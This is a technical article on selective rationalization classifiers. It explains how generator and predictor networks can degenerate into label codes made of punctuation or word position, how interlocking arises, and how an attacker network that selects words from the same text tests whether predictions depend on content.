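# Attack success rate as a test of selective rationalization models

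## How a selective rationalization model works

Selective rationalization is a way of building text classifiers that provide an explanation with each prediction. The classifier has two neural networks. The first, the generator, takes the whole text as input and selects a small part of it, usually a few words. The second, the predictor, assigns a label from those words alone. The selected words are called the rationale, and a reader can look at them to see why the model labelled a review positive, for example. Most work in the field builds on RNP, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016).

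The first example is a beer review that gives five stars for look and four for smell. The text moves between topics, mentioning the reviewer's surprise at the beer, its nice color, its low carbonation, and the caramel in its aroma. For the look rating, the rationale should be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody marks such phrases in the training data. The model gets only reviews and ratings, so it has to learn to select the phrase because it helps predict the rating.

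### The mask and the objective

Write the text as X, a sequence of l word vectors. The generator computes a selection probability for each word and then draws a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop). The resulting row of zeros and ones is the mask M, and the rationale is

Z = M ⊙ X = [M₁X₁, …, M_l X_l],

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. A word with a 1 passes through unchanged. A word with a 0 becomes a vector of zeros, which leaves a gap, so Z has as many positions as X. The predictor receives Z and nothing else.

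Lei and colleagues trained both networks to reduce the squared error on star ratings. Later papers mostly turn the ratings into classes. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the paper behind the attack test, write the objective as

min over θ_g, θ_p of H_c(Y, f_p(f_g(X))).

Here f_g is the generator with parameters θ_g, f_p is the predictor with parameters θ_p, f_g(X) is shorthand for the rationale Z, and Y is the true label. H_c is the cross-entropy, which for a known label is the average of −log of the probability that the predictor gives to that label. Both networks are trained with the same loss, so the predictor learns to predict the label from whatever rationale it receives, and the generator learns to select whatever rationale leads the predictor to the correct label.

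This loss is a stand-in for something that is hard to compute directly, the mutual information between rationale and label:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the text, one bit for two equally common classes. H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. The data fix H(Y), so maximizing the mutual information amounts to minimizing H(Y|Z). The cross-entropy gets at that quantity because it splits into two parts:

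H_c(Y, Ŷ|Z) = H(Y|Z) + D_KL(P(Y|Z) ‖ P(Ŷ|Z)).

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach on a given kind of rationale is therefore H(Y|Z), and a generator that lowers this minimum raises the mutual information.

The argument needs a predictor good enough to close the gap. Yu, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2021) state in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* that if both networks have sufficient representation power, a generator that is globally optimal for the joint loss also produces masks that are globally optimal for the mutual information. This result concerns only the best solution, and training can stop at a worse one.

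Nothing so far keeps the rationale short. The whole text would be a perfectly good solution, since no subset of X carries more information about Y than X does. RNP models therefore add a penalty on the mask. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, it is

Ω(M) = λ₁ · | ‖M‖₁ / l − s | + λ₂ · Σ |M_t − M_{t−1}|.

The first term, for sparsity, grows as the share of selected words moves away from a target s, say 10%. ‖M‖₁ is the number of selected words. The second term, for coherence, counts how often the mask switches between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term matters relative to the prediction loss.

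In a 40-word review with s at 10%, a four-word phrase in the middle of the text meets the target exactly and requires two switches. Four full stops scattered through the review also meet the target, but they require eight switches (seven if one of them ends the text), which the coherence term is meant to discourage. A single full stop requires two switches, the same as the phrase, and adds a small penalty for falling short of the target. The penalties control the size and shape of a rationale without regard to what its words mean.

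A draw of 0 or 1 has no useful derivative. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the generator's scores for "keep" and "drop" and replaces the draw with the output of a softmax over the noisy scores, which lies between 0 and 1 and changes gradually with the scores. The "straight-through" variant rounds this output to 0 or 1 in the forward pass but uses the gradient of the unrounded value in the backward pass.

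Bao, Chang, Yu and colleagues used the trick for rationales in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018). Lei and colleagues had sampled whole rationales and weighted the gradient by how well each one did, which is noisier. The rest of the method has changed little. *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same mask, joint loss and pair of penalties. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) combines straight-through Gumbel-softmax with a loss that pulls the rationale towards a target length.

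### What exclusion guarantees, and what it leaves open

The usual case for this design rests on what *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls "certification of exclusion": an unselected word is guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction. Many other explanation methods cannot promise this. A model with soft attention, for instance, gives every word a weight, and a word with a low weight can still change the output a good deal. In a rationalization model the weight is zero. (This is also why the rounding in the forward pass matters. A mask value of 0.1 would let a faint copy of the word through.)

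The guarantee that unselected words cannot affect the prediction holds only while the mask is fixed. The full prediction is f_p(M ⊙ X), where the generator computes the mask M from the whole text X. If the generator runs again on text in which an unselected word has changed, it may produce a different mask, which can change the output. Unselected words can therefore affect the prediction indirectly, through the mask, even though the predictor receives only the selected words.

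*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which the generator passes the label to the predictor through its choice of word. Suppose the generator can work out the label from the full text. It then selects the first word of the review whenever the label is 0 and the last word whenever the label is 1. The predictor needs only to check which end of the text the word came from, and it is right every time. The rationale is compact, at one word, and I(Y; Z) is at its maximum, but the rationale is worthless as an explanation. A beer review has about 145 words, so a generator that selects one word has about 145 positions to choose from, and a two-class label needs only two of them.

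Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for traces of this in trained models. They trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from the masks, without the words. For the RNP model on IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 69.11% of the time, where chance is 50%. On AGNews, which has four classes, it was right 41.4% of the time, where chance is 25%. On their Evidence Inference data, its accuracy was 33.45%, almost exactly the 33.33% expected by chance.

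These numbers show that the mask often carries information about the decision, but not that the predictor uses it, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. The mask could also carry this information for innocent reasons. Perhaps unhappy reviewers write longer texts or save their verdict for the end. To address part of this concern, Jacovi and Goldberg also counted punctuation marks, capital letters and similar features in the selected words and in the full text, then tried to predict the decision from each set of counts. On IMDB, the counts from RNP's selections gave 57.83% and those from the full text gave 51.22%. So selection had added some information to these counts that was not there in the full reviews. The gap is under seven points and is weak evidence on its own, but it is in the direction that the toy example predicts.

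The guarantee does not cover content dependence, which means that the predictor's output follows from the evidence the selected words give about the label, and not from a code shared with the generator. Suppose the rationale is "pours a lovely amber" and the predictor answers that the beer's appearance is good. The words support that answer no matter what selected them. Liu and colleagues show a contrasting example, which they say is cherry-picked, in which RNP correctly labels a beer's appearance positive from a rationale consisting only of ".". Full stops are common in both good and bad reviews, so this one can only indicate "positive" because the generator tends to select full stops from positive reviews and something else from negative ones.

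Exclusion holds in both cases because the predictor received only the selected words. Accuracy may also be equal, and when a model achieves it through such empty signals, this is called degeneration. The two cases differ when something other than the generator selects the words, so the test uses an attacker that selects from the same text. Content dependence also comes in degrees. "Ruby red-amber color" without "very pleasant" is about the right subject, but whether it counts as praise depends on a person's taste in beer.

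### The reviews and the measures

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of reviews. BeerAdvocate has about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell (later papers say aroma), palate and taste, plus an overall score. HotelReview covers hotels, usually by location, service and cleanliness. Each aspect is a separate task. For appearance, the model predicts whether the writer liked how the beer looked, using a review that also discusses the other aspects. The training data have only labels, but a small test set has human annotations of the relevant passages. In the beer reviews, these annotations mark whole sentences by aspect.

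Someone who likes a beer tends to rate all its aspects highly, and Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5% between aspects in the beer reviews. A model could therefore predict the appearance rating from a remark about taste. To reduce this correlation, they fitted a linear regression that predicts one aspect's rating from the other four and kept the reviews where its predictions were least accurate, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect. Liu and colleagues use this cleaned version because they want to study correlations that the generator adds, without those already in the data. The procedure weakens the link between aspect ratings but doesn't guarantee that every irrelevant word is independent of the label.

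The datasets in Liu and colleagues' experiments have these sizes:

| Aspect | Training reviews per class | Annotated test reviews (positive / negative) | Share of words annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 16,891 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer: aroma | 15,169 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer: palate | 13,652 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel: location | 7,236 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel: service | 50,742 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
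| Hotel: cleanliness | 75,049 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

The training sets are balanced and the annotated hotel sets are nearly balanced, but the annotated beer sets are very lopsided. A predictor that labeled every review in the appearance set "positive" would be right 98.6% of the time.

Papers report three measures. Accuracy is the share of predicted labels that are correct. Sparsity is the percentage of the text that the generator selects. Rationale F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of selected words that annotators also marked, and recall R is the share of marked words that the generator selected, so F1 is high only when both are high.

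RNP's results on the appearance task show how these measures interact. At a sparsity of 10.1%, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.7%, precision of 69.3%, recall of 37.6% and an F1 of 48.8. At 19.8%, the accuracy is 86.3% and the F1 is 72.1. Much of the rise in F1 comes simply from selecting more words. The annotators marked 18.5% of the words, so a generator that selects only 10% can recover little more than half of them, and its F1 can't exceed about 70 even with perfect precision. Scores at different sparsity levels are therefore not comparable. Scores from different papers are not closely comparable either. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports a precision of 86.14% for its own version of RNP on beer appearance with 10% selected, compared with the 69.3% that Liu and colleagues report.

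F1 comes closest of the three to measuring content, but it can reward uninformative tokens and penalize informative ones. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) defines precision on the beer data as the percentage of selected words that fall inside the annotation. Since the annotation covers whole sentences, a full stop at the end of an annotated sentence can count as a hit. A generator may also select words that bear on the label but that the annotators did not mark. On the hotel service task, RNP reaches an accuracy of 97.5% with an F1 of only 33.5, which could equally come from a predictor that reads meaningful but unmarked words or from one that reads a code.

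## How accurate predictions can come from meaningless words

The feature that carries a code between generator and predictor need not have anything to do with the label. Liu and colleagues call a pattern T trivial if it is independent of the label in the original data:

P(Y|T) = P(Y).

The full stop is an example of a meaningless word that can help predict the label. The predictor receives only the full stops that the generator g selects, so the relevant probability is P(Y|T, g), the distribution of labels among the reviews from which g selected the full stop T. This can be far from P(Y), the distribution of labels among all reviews. A correlation that exists only because of how the generator selects is a generator-added correlation.

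### A code made of punctuation

Take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each containing at least one full stop and one comma. The generator selects a single mark from each review, as follows:

| | Selects "." | Selects "," | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Negative reviews | 10 | 90 | 100 |

All 200 reviews contain a full stop, so P(Y=1 | the text contains ".") is 100/200, or 0.5. The generator selected a full stop from 100 of the reviews, and 90 of those are positive, so P(Y=1 | Z=".", g) is 0.9. A predictor that answers "positive" to a full stop and "negative" to a comma is right for 180 of the 200 reviews, an accuracy of 90%. The uncertainty about the label falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the rationale and the label share 0.53 bits of mutual information, which makes this a fairly good rationale by the training objective.

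The information comes from the generator, which reads the whole review. To select full stops from 90 of the positive reviews and only 10 of the negative ones, it must be able to tell the two groups apart. In effect, the generator classifies the reviews and uses punctuation to pass the result to the predictor. This code also works on new reviews if the generator classifies them equally well, so high accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule it out. But the code depends on how the punctuation is selected. If a coin toss chose between the full stop and the comma, the same predictor would be right half the time, and an attacker that selected full stops from negative reviews could reduce its accuracy further.

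Liu and colleagues trace the problem to an approximation in earlier work, which treated the rationale-label pairs seen in training as samples from P(Z, Y). These pairs are samples from P(Z, Y|g), and two variables that are independent in general can be dependent given g.

*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) addresses a different fault, in which the misleading correlation is already in the data. For example, a beer's aspect ratings are correlated with each other, which helps the predictor however the words are selected. The correlation in the table is not present in the 200 texts, so cleaning the dataset can't remove it.

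### How joint training strengthens the code

A 90/10 split can develop from a much smaller imbalance. Suppose that at the start of training the generator selects the full stop in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones, and the comma in the rest, because its random initial weights respond slightly to words of praise elsewhere in the text. The predictor's best estimate of the probability that a review is positive is then 0.55 for a full stop and 0.45 for a comma. For a positive review, the loss is −ln 0.55 = 0.60 with the full stop and −ln 0.45 = 0.80 with the comma. The gradient therefore pushes the generator towards full stops in positive reviews and, by the same arithmetic, towards commas in negative ones. As the predictor adjusts to the sharper split, the difference between the two losses grows. At 90/10 the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, a difference of 2.2 compared with 0.2 at the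 start.

Meanwhile, the predictor rarely trains on meaningful phrases, so it might give the correct label a probability of only 0.5 when it receives "ruby red-amber color". The loss would be 0.69, compared with an average of 0.33 for the punctuation code at 90/10. A generator that tried the phrase would therefore get a higher loss, even if a predictor trained on such phrases could reach 95% accuracy.

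A generator can only encode the label in meaningless words if it can work out the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tests a variant in which it clearly can, because the generator is also given the label predicted by a classifier trained on the full text. This extra input is meant to help the generator choose relevant words. On its own, it can make the problem worse, since the generator now only has to encode a label it already has. For a negative review that complains of a cloudy beer like "swamp water", this variant selected ". looks", "no" and "no". RNP's selection from the same review, "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no", was at least partly about the beer.

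Liu and colleagues also give a causal argument for the reinforcement. Each training step computes the generator's new parameters from the old ones, the selected pattern T and the label Y. The parameters are a common effect of T and Y, and two independent causes generally become dependent once their common effect is known. For example, if the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained. Strictly, the argument applies only to the reviews used in training, because a new review had no influence on the parameters. It isn't needed to explain the punctuation code, where the selected mark depends on the label because the generator reads the review, whether or not that review was used in training.

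### Degeneration and interlocking

The punctuation code is a case of degeneration. Its rationales are short and predict the label well, but they fail comprehensiveness, a further requirement that the unselected words be much less informative about the label than the selected ones. A review with one full stop removed still predicts the rating as well as before. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which introduced the requirement, enforces it by adding a second predictor, trained to recover the label from the unselected words, and training the generator to make that predictor fail.

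Comprehensiveness rules out the punctuation code, but it also penalizes some valid rationales. For example, a reviewer may praise a beer's color twice. If the generator selects only one of the two phrases, the other still predicts the label, even though the selected phrase is good evidence.

Interlocking is a different fault, described in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. The predictor trains only on what the generator selects, so it can overfit to a poor selection and do badly on a better one that it has never received. The generator then keeps the poor selection because it gives the lower loss. The paper's example has two sentences, X₁ and X₂, of which X₁ is the more informative. Its payoffs, written here as losses, are:

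| | Predictor overfits to X₁ | Predictor overfits to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects X₁ | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects X₂ | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1. But if the generator and the predictor have both settled on X₂, the loss is 2, and changing only one of them makes it worse. Switching the generator raises the loss to 10, and switching the predictor raises it to 20.

Changing the generator gradually does not help either. If it selects X₁ with probability p, the average loss is 20 − 19p with the first predictor and 2 + 8p with the second. Even with the better predictor at every p, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3 before it falls to 1 at p = 1. The general theorem has the same basis. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the selection probabilities, and the minimum of a set of linear functions is concave. A concave function can have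 a local minimum at each corner, where the generator always makes the same choice, and gradient descent may stop at the wrong one.

To produce interlocking on purpose, the same authors pre-trained RNP's predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review and then trained both networks as usual. First sentences are mostly about appearance. For aroma and palate they contain the annotated rationale in only 0.5% and 0.2% of test reviews. RNP's results were:

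| Aspect | Epochs of pre-training | Accuracy | Rationale F1 | First sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 82.6% | 61.5 | 14.5% |
| Aroma | 15 | 80.4% | 49.3 | 31.2% |
| Aroma | 20 | 76.8% | 11.0 | 80.5% |
| Palate | 10 | 77.3% | 5.5 | 63.9% |
| Palate | 15 | 77.1% | 1.3 | 83.1% |
| Palate | 20 | 75.6% | 0.6 | 100.0% |

The last row shows interlocking without degeneration. A generator that always selects the first sentence cannot pass on the label through its selection, so any information the predictor has about palate must come from the words of that sentence. The accuracy of 75.6% may reflect little information, since 77% of the palate development reviews are positive in the version of the data that Liu and colleagues use.

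Interlocking may also not fully explain that row. A version of the paper's own method that relies on soft attention, and should in theory be immune to interlocking, still selected the first sentence 97.3% of the time. The paper's tentative explanation is that the pre-trained predictor's gradients had become too small to be useful. The signs were milder on the ordinary beer data, where RNP trained on aroma or palate selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of samples during the first seven epochs.

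Degeneration can occur even when the model is not stuck. If the generator can infer every label, a one-word code reaches the lowest possible prediction loss with almost no length penalty, so it can be among the best solutions the objective allows. A better optimizer would not remove a code that is already optimal, but it would help interlocked models, which are in a worse solution than they could have reached. The two faults can occur together, as in the punctuation example, where the code persists because the predictor lacks training on real phrases.

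### Two recent attempts at a cure

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, attribute interlocking partly to the mask being made of zeros and ones. The predictor's parameters change a little at every step, but the mask may stay the same for many steps until some word's score crosses the threshold. In the meantime, the predictor overfits to the mask. Their method, GenSPP, trains the generator and predictor separately. It keeps a population of generators, freezes each one, trains a predictor from scratch on its selections, and scores the pair. It then recombines and randomly alters the best generators to form the next generation.

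Training a new predictor from scratch removes interlocking, because the predictor has not adapted to an earlier selection, but the generator can still encode the label in meaningless words. A new predictor trained on the punctuation generator's output would learn to treat full stops as positive and would reach 90% accuracy again. GenSPP scores each generator-predictor pair on prediction loss and on the length and fragmentation of the rationale. A single full stop scores well on length and fragmentation because it is short and unbroken.

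Ruggeri and Signorelli's results give some reason to think this can happen. One of their datasets consists of random 20-character strings, each containing exactly one of the sequences "aba", "baa" and "abc", which determines its class. They added fragments of the other sequences so that part of a sequence would not be enough to identify the class. Four existing models, which selected about three characters each, scored between 99.4 and 99.9 for classification F1 but only between 50.2 and 65.7 for rationale F1. GenSPP selected 2.29 characters on average and scored 99.0 for classification F1 and 76.0 for rationale F1. If all three characters are needed, an average of 2.29 should not be enough for near-perfect classification unless the generator's choice of characters supplies some of the information.

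On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, GenSPP had the best rationale F1 (42.6, against 36.2 for the next best model) and learned to select nothing from negative examples. Ruggeri and Signorelli present this as useful flexibility, which is somewhat sensible because a harmless post has no hateful words to select. But it also lets the predictor get the answer by checking whether it received any words. Its prediction could therefore be independent of what the selected words mean, even though they may well be the right ones.

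In the same study, a model classified almost as accurately with much worse rationales. Ruggeri and Signorelli first trained the generator to signal the label through its selection of the first word, then trained the model normally. On HateXplain, this bad start lowered the rationale F1 of FR, a model whose generator and predictor share an encoder, from 31.2 to 7.2, but lowered its classification F1 only from 72.1 to 71.0. GenSPP recovered to a rationale F1 of 42.8 when given 150 generations, though only one generator in its starting population had the bad start.

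Zhao and colleagues, in their October 2025 preprint, use a broader term, "mode collapse", for any case in which the predictor is correct while the generator keeps producing poor rationales. It covers correlations already in the data as well as partial and complete degeneration. They describe the generator as an actor and the predictor as a critic that estimates how good each selection is. The generator learns from the "advantage", the estimated gain from a new selection over the current one. If an error in the predictor's estimate cancels that gain, the advantage is zero, the gradient vanishes, and the generator stops exploring. Their theorem seems too broad, since it requires only a nonzero error, while by their own equation the advantage disappears only when the error offsets the gain.

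Their remedy adds training steps that freeze first the generator and then the predictor while the other learns. After 20 epochs of pre-training on first sentences, the palate model reached a rationale F1 of 67.1 and an accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 0.6 and 75.6% for RNP. Zhao and colleagues call the experiment a test of degeneration, but it uses the set-up designed to produce interlocking, so it shows little about whether the remedy would break up a punctuation code. The term "degeneration" is also too broad for the attack test, because a correlation in the data remains when another network selects the words, whereas one added by the generator can vanish or even reverse.

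### The random-selection experiment

Liu and colleagues used an experiment on the beer aroma data to argue that generator-added correlations occur in practice. They removed the prediction loss from the generator's training and kept only the sparsity constraint, so that it selected about 10% of each review at random. A predictor trained on these fragments was about 95% accurate, close to one trained on full texts. To check whether the fragments contained enough sentiment to explain this, they gave the same fragments to the full-text predictor. It was about 58% accurate on the training set, where chance is 50%. They concluded that the first predictor had learned to treat trivial patterns as signs of the label.

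The predictor reached 95% accuracy on training reviews but did poorly on validation reviews, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on trivial patterns. This result does not fit well with a code like the one in the punctuation example, which carries over to new reviews because the generator can classify them. Here the generator never received labels or feedback from the predictor, so nothing trained it to select different words from positive and negative reviews. The lack of feedback also removed the means by which training is supposed to strengthen a code.

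Memorization could explain most of the result. The training set has 30,338 reviews averaging 144 words, so each fragment has about 14 words, usually enough to identify the review it came from. The recurrent network that Liu and colleagues describe, with 200 units and 100-dimensional word vectors, has roughly 180,000 weights, or about six for each label it would have to store. The predictor can nearly memorize the fragments if the random selections stay the same between epochs. Changing the selections makes the task harder but exposes the predictor to more of each review over time.

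Chance correlations would also help during training. If a rare word unrelated to the label appears in 20 of the fragments, there is about a 12% chance that it will be split 14 to 6 or more unevenly between the classes. A vocabulary with thousands of rare words will contain hundreds of these correlations, none of which will help on new reviews.

The 58% is also better read as a rough lower limit on how much sentiment the fragments contain. The full-text predictor learned from complete reviews but was tested on inputs with nine out of ten words blank, so it may have missed sentiment that was there. EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random subsets of the input, is meant to avoid this mismatch.

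Two controls would help separate the explanations. One is to shuffle the labels and retrain. If the predictor still reached about 95%, memorization alone would be enough to produce that accuracy. The other is to draw new random fragments from the same training reviews after training. The predictor's accuracy would be much lower on these if it had memorized particular fragments, and about the same if it had learned real sentiment.

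Validation accuracy is also useful here, but the baseline for aroma is 75% rather than 50%, because 75% of its validation set is positive. Ruggeri and Signorelli also report leakage between the training, development and test splits of the beer and hotel datasets. Leakage would tend to raise the validation accuracy of a predictor that memorizes, so the poor result is stronger evidence than it would be without leakage.

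The experiment shows that a predictor can reach high training accuracy on words selected without regard to the label. Showing that a trained RNP model uses a correlation added by its generator requires a generator that learned from labels, as in the attack experiments that Liu and colleagues present as further support.

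## Building an attacker that selects from the same text

The attack test keeps the predictor but replaces the generator with a second selecting network, the attacker. The attacker picks words from the same text, but Liu and colleagues train it to make the predictor give a wrong label. If the predictor relies on the meaning of the words, the attacker can find few words that produce that label in a review that contains no evidence for it. If the predictor relies on a code it shares with the generator, the attacker can use that code to produce the wrong label.

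### What the attacker can do

The attacker can only keep or drop words, not add, replace or reorder them, so every attack rationale is something the generator could have selected from the same review. During training, the attacker uses information that an outsider would rarely have: the true labels and the predictor's gradients, which show how a small change in each word's mask value would change the output.

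These powers make the attacker useful for diagnosing a rationalization model but unrealistic as an intruder. Someone who wanted to fool the model could write a misleading review but couldn't choose which of its words reach the predictor, because the generator does that. Attacks that insert text are closer to what such a person could do. So the success rate doesn't estimate how easily an outsider could fool the model, although Liu and colleagues borrow the measure from security research and treat a low rate as a sign of robustness.

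The attacker's objective is

min over θ_a of H_c(Y_A, f_p(f_a(X))).

Here f_a is the attacker with parameters θ_a, f_a(X) is the attack rationale Z_A, and Y_A is the attack's target label. This is RNP's loss with a wrong label in place of the true one, and training updates only the attacker's parameters. With two classes, Y_A = 1 − Y. With more than two, Liu and colleagues draw Y_A at random from the wrong classes to spread the attacks evenly over them.

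The random draw causes a difficulty with three or more classes because the attacker, as the objective is written, receives X but not Y_A. With three classes, its input doesn't indicate which of the two wrong labels was drawn. Suppose it selects words that make the predictor give one wrong label a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.01. Its average loss is about 2.31, because the label with probability 0.01 is drawn half the time. Words that give each wrong label a probability of 0.495 produce a loss of only 0.70. The loss is therefore lower for an even split between the wrong labels, and even an attacker that caused a wrong prediction every time would match the drawn label only half the time. Giving the attacker the target as an extra input would solve both problems, as would using a separate attacker for each target class.

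### One training step

For two classes, one round of training in Liu and colleagues' implementation goes as follows:

1. The generator and the attacker each select words from the same batch of reviews, which gives Z and Z_A.
2. The predictor classifies Z, and the loss H_c(Y, f_p(Z)) updates the generator and the predictor.
3. With those two networks fixed, the predictor classifies Z_A, and the loss H_c(1 − Y, f_p(Z_A)) updates the attacker.

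In the full A2I method, step 2 also includes a loss on the predictor's outputs for the attack rationales. This loss uses a detached copy of Z_A, so its gradient doesn't reach the attacker. Liu and colleagues leave this loss out when they test a plain RNP model, so the attacker has no influence on the model it attacks.

Fixing the predictor's weights in step 3 does not block the gradient, which still passes through the predictor to its input. Since Z_t = M_t X_t for the word at position t, the derivative of the attacker's loss L with respect to the mask value is

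∂L/∂M_t = (∂L/∂Z_t) · X_t.

A negative value means that letting more of the word through would bring the predictor closer to the wrong label, so the update raises the attacker's score for keeping that word. The predictor's weights have to stay fixed. Otherwise, training could lower the loss more easily by teaching the predictor to label positive reviews as negative, and the test would no longer be of the original predictor.

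In the punctuation example from the previous section, the predictor gives the positive label a probability of 0.9 when it receives a full stop and 0.1 when it receives a comma. For a negative review, the attacker aims at "positive", so its loss is 0.11 with the full stop and 2.30 with the comma. If it selects the full stop with probability q and the comma otherwise, its expected loss is about 2.30 − 2.20q, which falls steadily as q rises. For positive reviews, the same arithmetic pushes it towards commas. Training ends with these selections:

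| | Generator selects "." | Generator selects "," | Attacker selects "." | Attacker selects "," |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Negative reviews | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0 |

With the same reviews and the same predictor, the predictor is right for 180 of the 200 reviews when the generator selects the text and for none when the attacker does. A code based on word position would fail in the same way, because the attacker can select the first or last word of any review. But if the predictor predicts "positive" only for phrases such as "ruby red-amber color", the attacker has to find such a phrase in a negative review, and a review that compares the beer to swamp water may not contain one.

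### When an attack exists

Liu and colleagues turn this example into a general claim. Suppose the generator g has made a trivial pattern t₊ look positive, so that P(Y=1|Z=t₊, g) > P(Y=1). Then some attacker g_a reverses the association:

P(Y=1|Z_A=t₊, g_a) < P(Y=1).

The claim assumes that the attacker can be any function of the text. It is based on the stronger corollary that if P(Y=1|Z=t) is strictly between 0 and 1, some selector can move the probability to any other value in that range.

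Liu and colleagues appeal to a general property of conditional probability, but a direct construction also works. Let the pattern t occur in a share a of positive texts and a share b of negative ones, with the two classes equally common. The attacker selects t from a fraction u of the positive texts that contain it and a fraction v of the negative ones. Then

P(Y=1|Z_A=t, g_a) = au / (au + bv).

If a and b are both above zero, the choice of u and v can produce any value. For the full stop, a = b = 1. The generator has u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, which gives 0.9. Swapping u and v gives 0.1, and selecting full stops only from negative reviews gives 0.

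A second corollary deals with real evidence. If a phrase r₊ never occurs in negative texts, then b = 0, and the expression equals 1 whenever the attacker selects the phrase at all. No selector can make it a sign of a negative review. (The corollary as printed has the two labels crossed in its conclusion, but the surrounding argument makes the meaning clear.)

Neither corollary gives how many texts an attack would work on. Suppose a phrase of praise occurs in 60% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. An attacker that selects it only from negative reviews makes it a perfect sign of a negative label, so the first corollary applies to this phrase just as it does to a full stop. But the attacker can use the phrase on only 2% of negative reviews. The full stop is so useful to an attacker because nearly every review contains one.

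A selector can also build a code from uninformative features that an adversary can rarely exploit. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 14 images in two classes. In the first class, six images show a different fruit each and the seventh shows six fish. In the second class, six images show one of those fish each and the seventh shows all six fruits. Each particular fruit occurs once in each class, so it carries no information about the label on its own. A selector can still use fruit to mean the first class and fish to mean the second, and an adversary can exploit this only on the two images that show six items, a seventh of the total. "Any fruit" is informative, though, since six of the seven images with fruit belong to the first class. Whether the code counts as trivial therefore depends on whether the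 pattern is defined as a particular fruit or as fruit in general.

The second corollary is also limited. It rules out using r₊ against negative reviews, but the attacker can select other text, and a two-class predictor must label even "the" or a comma. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, show how much the default answer can matter. Their model detects abusive Wikipedia comments, and they set its output for an empty rationale to a 5% probability of abuse. One of their made-up comments includes "moron, please leave me alone". If an attacker selected "please leave me", the predictor would probably answer "not abusive", which is wrong for the comment but reasonable for those three words. The attack would succeed without any code between generator and predictor.

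### Earlier adversaries

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of training a network to select evidence for the wrong label. Its method, CAR, is designed to produce separate rationales for and against a label, such as the pros and cons in a product review. CAR uses three players for each class. For the positive class, a factual generator selects words from positive reviews and a counterfactual generator selects words from negative reviews. A discriminator estimates the probability that a selection came from the factual generator, and both generators learn to raise that estimate. The counterfactual generator therefore has to find words in a negative review that look like a selection from a positive one.

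Chang and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which a text is a bag of words that occur independently of each other within each class. A generator can select a word only if the text contains it, so the counterfactual generator can't select a word from more negative reviews than it occurs in. Their theorem gives its best strategy for word i as

min{how often the factual generator selects i, how often i occurs in the other class}.

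If the factual generator selects full stops from 90% of positive reviews, the counterfactual generator can match all 90%. If the factual generator selects the phrase of praise from the earlier example, treated as a single word, the counterfactual generator can match at most 2%. The factual generator benefits only from words that the counterfactual generator can't match, so punctuation is a bad choice. This comparison supplies the frequencies that the two corollaries leave out. But as Wäldchen and colleagues point out, words in real texts are correlated, their importance depends on context, and the result does not measure how well imperfectly trained players will do.

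Liu and colleagues' attacker does much the same thing as CAR's counterfactual generator, but against a different network. CAR's discriminator keeps learning to distinguish the two kinds of selection, so the adversary affects the final model. In the test of plain RNP, the predictor learns only from the generator's selections, and the attacker can expose a code but does not remove it.

Chang and colleagues also tested their counterfactual rationales on people, who had not been trained with the generator and so could judge the selected words only by their meaning. Crowd workers saw only those words from 100 reviews per task and guessed the sentiment. From CAR's counterfactual selections, they guessed the opposite of the true label in 68% of cases for beer appearance, 59% for aroma and 69% for palate, where random guessing would give 50%. When they also had to identify the right aspect, the figures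 fell to 41%, 13% and 43%, against 16.7% for random guessing. In one review that was positive about a beer's appearance, the counterfactual generator selected "really light body like water", a complaint about how the beer feels in the mouth. Real reviews therefore contain evidence that can mislead a reader who judges by content, though some of it concerns the wrong aspect. The second corollary requires that the evidence never occur with the other label, which is a strong condition for such data.

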